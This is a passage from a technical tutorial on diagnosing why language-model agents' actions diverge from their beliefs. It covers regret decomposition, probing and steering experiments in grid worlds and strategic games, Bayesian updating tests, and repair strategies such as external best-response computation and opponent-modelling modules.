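This table is needed because two overall percentages don't show whether A reports and acts correctly in the same runs. If A reports correctly in half its runs and acts correctly in half, these may be the same runs or completely different ones. In a contest, the examiner should also record what B believes after A acts and compare it with what B believes in matched runs where A does nothing.

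## Finding where a failure arises and repairing it

The right repair for a robot's bad move depends on the cause. The robot may have a wrong belief about what the other robot will do. It may have an accurate belief but want something its designers didn't intend, such as getting through quickly even if that causes damage. Or it may have an accurate belief and the intended aims, yet fail to choose the action that follows from them.

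Suppose the other robot goes with probability 0.6, and three robots all go when they meet it. Each loses an average of 8 points per meeting compared with waiting, but for a different reason:

| Cause of the bad move | Believed chance that the other goes | Cost of a collision to this robot | Value of going, as this robot should see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief | 0.2 | 20 | 4 |
| Unwanted preference | 0.6 | 2 | 2.8 |
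| Failure to turn belief and preference into action | 0.6 | 20 | −8 |

Only the robot in the last row acts against its own belief and values. But an examiner who assumes that every robot gives collisions the same weight as its designers do will calculate a belief-action gap of 8 points for the robot in the middle row too. To tell the two robots apart, the examiner needs a separate measure of their values.

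### Splitting regret into two parts

Okcu and colleagues start from the regret an agent should expect under its own belief. For each thing the other robot might do, one compares the chosen action with the action that would have been best, then averages the losses. This expected regret divides exactly into two parts:

- Expected regret = Σ P(*b*) × [max U(*a′*, *b*) − U(*a*, *b*)]
- Belief-action gap = max EU(*a′*) − EU(*a*)
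- Value of missing information = Σ P(*b*) × max U(*a′*, *b*) − max EU(*a′*)

Here *a* is the action the agent chose, and each maximum runs over all its available actions *a′*.

A robot that believes *p*, the probability that the other robot goes, is 0.2 and decides to wait has an expected regret of 8. Four times in five the other robot also waits and this robot misses a gain of 10; otherwise it loses nothing by waiting. It could have avoided 4 points of this regret using only what it already believed, because going had an expected value 4 points higher than waiting. To avoid the other 4, it would have had to learn the other robot's choice in advance.

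| Action at *p* = 0.2 | Expected regret | Belief-action gap | Value of missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Go | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Even a robot that decides perfectly has an expected regret of 4 here. A sensor or a message could reduce that, but better decision-making could not.

The examiner still has to compare the agent's belief with the facts, because both parts use the agent's own probabilities and so don't reveal whether that belief is wrong.

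### Measuring the gap in a grid world

Okcu and colleagues applied this method to gpt-oss-20b in the key-and-door task described earlier. The beliefs were about where the agent was on the grid, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The task contained no other agents, so the results show how the method works but not how well models use beliefs about others.

The data covered 200 runs and 3,194 decisions. For each decision, the researchers compared the move the model made after reasoning with the move it made when they forced it to answer immediately. They took the model's beliefs from probes and estimated its values with inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the values that would make an agent's observed choices most likely. They assumed that the model judged each move by the state it led to and chose among moves according to a softmax rule.

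| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of missing information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Spread of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

The belief-action gap fell by 43 percent, although the decoded belief became less precise. On states absent from their training data, the probes identified the agent's exact location 34.8 percent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 percent after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can bring actions into line with beliefs without improving the beliefs. On the same states, the gap fell from 0.316 to 0.199, but expected regret fell only from 0.700 to 0.670.

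The estimated values are the weakest part of this analysis. They correctly predicted only 29.2 percent of new moves before reasoning and 45.2 percent after it, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four moves. Moves often look like mistakes under values that predict them poorly, so some of the fall in the gap may reflect only a better fit. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so a point of regret may not mean quite the same thing in both.

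Inferring a robot's values from its choices can hide the failure the examiner is looking for. If a robot always goes because it ignores its belief, the examiner may infer that it doesn't mind collisions, and so see no gap between its belief and its actions.

The decoded belief may have become less precise only because the researchers read it from a different place. They took the pre-reasoning activations from the end of the prompt, which had just displayed the grid, and the later ones from the end of the reasoning, where the model was about to name a move. When asked about its surroundings, the model answered about as accurately before its choice settled (82.8 percent) as afterwards (83.0 percent).

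These reports give more direct evidence that some bad moves don't come from wrong beliefs. In three decisions where the model walked into a wall, it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. The researchers also tracked its preferred move as it reasoned. Of 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, 66 occurred while the model was right about all six facts they asked about: whether each neighboring cell was a wall, whether the model had the key and whether the door was open. But a model can be right about all six and still be wrong about which route leads to the goal.

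Okcu and colleagues changed the model's move far more often by editing its written reasoning than by editing its activations. When they added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, it switched to that choice in every case where it had been less than 70 percent inclined towards the move it would otherwise have made. Where it had been at least 95 percent inclined, it still switched 62.5 percent of the time. A neutral sentence changed its preference in only 9.6 percent of cases. Pushing its activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6 percent of the time, no more often than a random push did, although a classifier could predict fairly well from the same activations how decided the model was.

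### How well models form beliefs about opponents

Sobotka and colleagues studied beliefs about other players by having Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b play the repeated two-action games described earlier and two games with hidden information. In a version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one of 20 cards and bet over three rounds. In The Chameleon, three of four players know a secret word and the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each player gives a one-word clue, then all four vote on who the chameleon is.

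The researchers compared decoded and reported beliefs about five hidden facts: an opponent's strategy, a game's equilibrium, an opponent's card, the secret word and the chameleon's identity. The decoded beliefs were more accurate than the reported ones for every fact except the secret word. The researchers had no trained probe for the secret word, and instead measured how closely the model's activations matched its internal representation of each candidate word.

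Sobotka and colleagues call the difference between the truth and the belief an agent forms the observation-belief gap. It grew when a model had to combine several steps of inference. In every version of this test, the opponent was one of two types, and the model saw a record of its actions:

- **One step:** the prompt gives each type's strategy, such as choosing A with probability 0.28 or 0.63. The model has to match the record to one of them.
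- **Two steps:** each type has different strategies for red and blue rounds, so the model has to sort the record by color before matching it.
- **Three steps:** the prompt gives only each type's payoffs. The model has to work out the equilibrium strategy for each type and then match the record.

Probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75 percent of the time with one step. Accuracy fell below 65 percent with two steps, and with three it fell further or leveled off, in some cases close to the 50 percent that guessing would give. A more flexible probe and the models' own reports showed the same decline, so the simplicity of the original probe doesn't explain it. Part of the decline at three steps may come from the games, since two payoff tables can have nearly the same equilibrium strategy, leaving any observer unable to tell the types apart.

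### Whether beliefs change by the right amount

An accurate belief can still respond badly to new evidence. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues used the Bayesian coherence coefficient, which Sohaib Imran and colleagues had proposed in 2025. It compares changes in the log odds of two hypotheses, *z* and *z′*, with the changes that Bayes's rule requires:

- Actual change = log [*b*ₜ(*z*) / *b*ₜ(*z′*)] − log [*b*ₜ₋₁(*z*) / *b*ₜ₋₁(*z′*)]
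- Required change = log [P(observation | *z*) / P(observation | *z′*)]

Here *b*ₜ(*z*) is the probability the agent gives to *z* after round *t*. In the aisle, an assertive robot waits with probability 0.2 and a cautious one with probability 0.8. Seeing the other robot wait should therefore change the log odds that it is assertive by log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. An agent that lowers its probability that the other robot is assertive from 0.5 to 0.2 makes this change. One that lowers it only to 0.35 changes the log odds by −0.62, less than half as much as it should.

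The coefficient is the correlation between the actual and required changes across many games. An agent that always makes half the required change would still have a correlation of 1, so the researchers also measured the slope of the line relating the two, which would be 0.5 for this agent.

At first, the decoded beliefs changed much more coherently than the reported ones, and Llama's changed by about the right amount. Their coherence then fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 in the repeated games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. The slope fell too, so the models were reacting too little to new evidence.

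Underreacting late in the game does an agent little harm if the opponent never changes. Raising a probability from 0.97 to 0.99 changes the log odds about as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.75, but it will rarely change the best action. In the warehouse, an update may turn a cautious robot into an assertive one, and the same underreaction would then cause repeated collisions.

The researchers also found that the opponent's first and most recent actions were the easiest to decode from Llama's activations, and those in the middle were the hardest. They suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating early, defecting in the middle and cooperating again at the end. This worry is reasonable, but they didn't test such an opponent, and an action that is hard to decode may still influence the model.

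### Whether models act on the beliefs they form

Sobotka and colleagues used steering to test whether the decoded beliefs affect choices. They added the probe's weights to the model's activations, for example to push it towards expecting a particular strategy from its opponent, and compared its choices with those it made when the opponent actually played that way. In the repeated games, steering moved the model's choices closer to those it made against the real strategy in about 70 percent of trials, against 50 percent by chance. For gpt-oss-20b in poker, steering did hardly better than chance. It also failed in The Chameleon, where the researchers again had no trained probe for the secret word. The beliefs therefore have some effect on choices, but it is unreliable.

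They also calculated that the models would have earned more in about 95 percent of the repeated games by playing the best response to their decoded beliefs. Best responses to their reported beliefs would also have earned more than the models' own play.

The 95 percent figure can mislead because it counts any gain, however small. The models chose partly at random, and even a model that chose the better action 99 times in 100 would earn slightly more by always choosing it. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama got only 34.4 percent of the way from random play to the best possible play, about what an agent would achieve by choosing the better action two times in three. Best-responding to its decoded beliefs would have closed 96.2 percent of the remaining gap.

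These losses could have causes other than a failure to use beliefs. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, and if the draws are independent, one action is dominant in half of all such games. In the paper's sample game, B pays more than A whatever the opponent does. B is therefore the right choice under any belief, and a model that chooses A has misused the payoff table. Repeating the calculation only for games without a dominant action would show how much of the loss involves beliefs.

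Some of the loss came from Llama's unwanted preference for the letter A. When the best action was labeled A, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when it was labeled B, Llama gave it a much lower probability. The preference stayed with the letter A when the researchers listed B first, so it did not depend on which option came first.

Sobotka and colleagues couldn't probe models available only through an interface, so they asked the models for their beliefs and compared these with their choices. Stronger models did better, nearly closing the gap between beliefs and choices in the simplest games, but the gap reopened in slightly larger ones. Best-responding to its reported beliefs would have raised GPT-5.4 mini's expected payoff in only 8.5 percent of games with two actions, but in 28.1 percent of games with three.

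### What decoding can and cannot establish

A probe may find information that the model doesn't use. Sobotka and colleagues reply that every part of the network begins by applying a linear operation to the activations it receives, so the next part can access anything a linear probe can read. They also found that the information was still readable in the layers where the model forms its choice. This shows that the model could use the information, but not that it has learned to.

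They regard such unused information as one form of the belief-action gap, and they correctly note that the payoff calculation holds whether or not the model uses what the probe reads. But the calculation needed only the opponent's strategy, which can be estimated nearly as well by counting the opponent's moves as by using the probe. It therefore shows that the model would do better by counting those moves and calculating a best response, not that the model had reached a conclusion and then disregarded it.

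The right repair depends on where the failure arises. If a model uses an accurate belief but calculates badly, it needs help with the calculation. If the information doesn't affect the decision, writing it into the prompt may be enough.

One result suggests that models can make good choices without good beliefs. In a version of the three-step test where the prompt always gave the payoffs, Llama made the best response 94 percent of the time and Qwen 86 percent. Both did better than in the one-step version, although their beliefs about the opponent's type were hardest to decode in this version. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may respond directly to the record and the payoffs without working out the type, and that the strategies listed in the other prompts may have misled them.

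The rise may have a simpler explanation. In the three-step version, the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy of a zero-sum game. If that strategy mixes two actions, both of the model's actions are worth the same. In the paper's sample prompt, for instance, A and B are each worth about 6.4 against one type and 6.1 against the other. The model can't choose wrongly in such a game, and its measured success depends on how the researchers score ties. The rise is therefore weak evidence that models choose well without beliefs.

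### Putting the belief in the prompt

The most direct repair is to tell the model what it should believe. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the decoded beliefs into the prompt, the models' choices changed considerably and their preference for one letter weakened, but their payoffs didn't consistently improve. Riemer and colleagues got a similar result when they told Llama 3 its opponent's next move.

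Supplying beliefs worked better in the household tasks described earlier, where it raised Qwen-27B's success rate. An agent in those tasks may be unable to see what its partner knows, so the belief gives it information it lacks. In a repeated matrix game, the prompt already contains the record of past play. The model may still have difficulty multiplying probabilities by payoffs, which it has to do even when it is given a belief.

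An examiner can separate these difficulties by giving help in stages. Suppose an aisle robot waits when *p* is 0.2. The examiner first adds to the prompt that the other robot will go with probability 0.2. If the robot still waits, the examiner also states that going is worth 4 points on average and waiting 0. If the robot goes only after the second addition, it had trouble with the calculation. If it still waits, it may have a goal other than points or a preference for the word "wait". The examiner can check for the word preference by renaming the actions.

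### Letting the model reason

The fall in the belief-action gap from 0.467 to 0.268 is the clearest evidence here that reasoning helps, because both figures come from the same model on the same decisions. But the result comes from the grid world and depends on the doubtful value estimates. Also, without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b spread its moves much less evenly across the four directions and leaned towards moving right, so reasoning may help mainly by overcoming such habits.

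In the tests by Sobotka and colleagues, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out their reasoning before answering. They reported more accurate beliefs than the other models in almost all the games, mostly didn't have the letter preference, and lost Bayesian coherence more slowly. But they also differ from those models in size and training, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from reasoning.

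More reasoning doesn't always help. On average, gpt-oss-20b's preferred move changed six times before it settled, and some of those changes were for the worse. A designer might instead require the model to state a probability, calculate the value of each action and then choose. This would at least let an examiner see which step went wrong. However, in their number-guessing experiment, Trencsenyi and colleagues found no significant benefit from writing down a prediction first.

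### Calculating the best response outside the model

A program can also do the calculation. In the aisle, it would get *p* from the model, calculate 10 − 30*p*, and make the robot go if the result is positive. The model then cannot choose an action that contradicts its reported belief, and the designer's payoffs replace the model's preferences.

Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Thoughts*, describe a more elaborate program for games with too many actions to list. In its simplest form, it works like this:

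1. It asks the model for a move many times and treats the frequencies as a level-0 strategy.
2. It draws moves from that strategy, tells the model that the opponent is likely to play them, and collects the model's replies.
3. It simulates each reply against more moves drawn from the level-0 strategy and records which earns most.
4. It repeats the simulation many times. The share of simulations each reply wins becomes its probability in the level-1 strategy, and the program returns to step 2 to build the next level.

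One variant responds to an even mixture of all earlier levels, as in fictitious play. Another responds to an equilibrium among the strategies found so far. Kempinski and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B on games that included auctions and resource allocation. They report stronger strategies than the model produced when they asked it directly or told it to predict the opponent's strategy first. The strategies were also less exploitable, meaning that an opponent who knew them would gain less from that knowledge. Llama 2 is an old model, and stronger models may benefit less from the method.

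The program makes the calculation reliable, but its assumption about the opponent can still be wrong. In the aisle, its strategies would alternate between going and waiting as the level rises, like those of the level-k robots, so the right choice still depends on the kind of opponent. The program infers this from the model's own play rather than from what the opponent has done. It also needs the rules and payoffs in a form it can simulate, which would be hard to supply for a negotiation or a household task.

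### Adding modules that model other agents

A wrong belief needs a different repair. Hypothetical Minds, an agent that Logan Cross and colleagues described in 2024, uses a language model to propose hypotheses, in ordinary words, about another player's strategy. The agent scores each hypothesis by how well it predicts what that player does next, and uses those that predict well to plan its own actions. This resembles Bayesian reasoning about types, except that nobody has to list the types in advance. If the third maker's robots appear in the warehouse, such an agent could propose a new description of them. However, the model still has to generate a suitable hypothesis, and an accurate one helps only if the agent acts on it.

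Extra modules can also make results worse. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had three agents deliver food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city. Each agent controlled one resource and had up to seven turns. A district's health started at 100 and fell when its supplies ran low, so the agents had to coordinate their routes. The researchers switched two modules on and off:

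- In one, the agent wrote down what it expected the other agents to do.
- In the other, it wrote down its beliefs about the city and its plans. A logic program checked these for contradictions, and the agent had up to three attempts to correct them.

GPT-4o did well in every condition, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar scores. Llama 3.1 8B did best with only the module for predicting others, and got worse when the researchers added the other module. Weaker models often predicted their partners wrongly and then coordinated badly. Kostka and Chudziak suggest that the additional reasoning overloaded these models.

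GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the OpenAI models tested, improved with both modules, while GPT-4o already scored so well that it had little room to improve. The evidence therefore doesn't support a simple rule that modules help strong models and hurt weak ones. The researchers calculated confidence intervals but did no formal significance tests, and all five models date from 2024 or earlier. The logic program could detect only contradictions, so it would miss a false belief that is consistent with the agent's other beliefs. For example, an agent could consistently believe that its partner will deliver food to district 4 while the partner is heading to district 2.

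A prediction module can do harm. Suppose an aisle robot correctly goes whenever *p* is 0.2 and earns an average of 4 points per meeting. If a new module raises false alarms at random in three meetings out of ten, and the robot waits each time, its average falls to 2.8. The module is worth having only if its warnings tend to come when the other robot is about to go.

### From symptom to next test

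Different causes call for different repairs, and most symptoms have more than one possible cause. The table gives a likely cause for each symptom and a test that could confirm it or rule it out.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The reported belief is wrong, and the action fits it | Wrong belief | State the true probability in the prompt and see whether the action changes |
| The decoded belief is accurate, but the reported one is wrong | Poor reporting, or a probe that makes the inference itself | Train the same kind of predictor on the prompt alone, then ask for the belief again after the model has reasoned |
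| The belief is accurate at first but lags behind later evidence | Too little updating | Change the other agent's behavior partway through and compare each update with Bayes's rule |
| The action changes when the labels are swapped | Preference for a label | Use both labelings and see what remains of the gap |
| The agent switches actions at a consistent but unexpected probability | Preference that differs from the stated payoffs | Change the payoffs and see whether the switching point moves as that preference predicts |
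| The action is still wrong when the prompt states the correct belief | Failure to turn belief into action, or an unwanted preference | State the expected value of each action as well |
| The action is right although the belief is wrong | Dominant action, luck, or a habit learned from past results | Choose payoffs that make the best action depend on the belief |
| The agent makes the best response to an accurate belief but often regrets it | Missing information | Offer the information at a cost and see whether the agent buys it only when it is worth the price |
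| A new belief module makes results worse | Wrong predictions, or distraction by the extra text | Replace the predictions with correct ones, then with irrelevant text of the same length |
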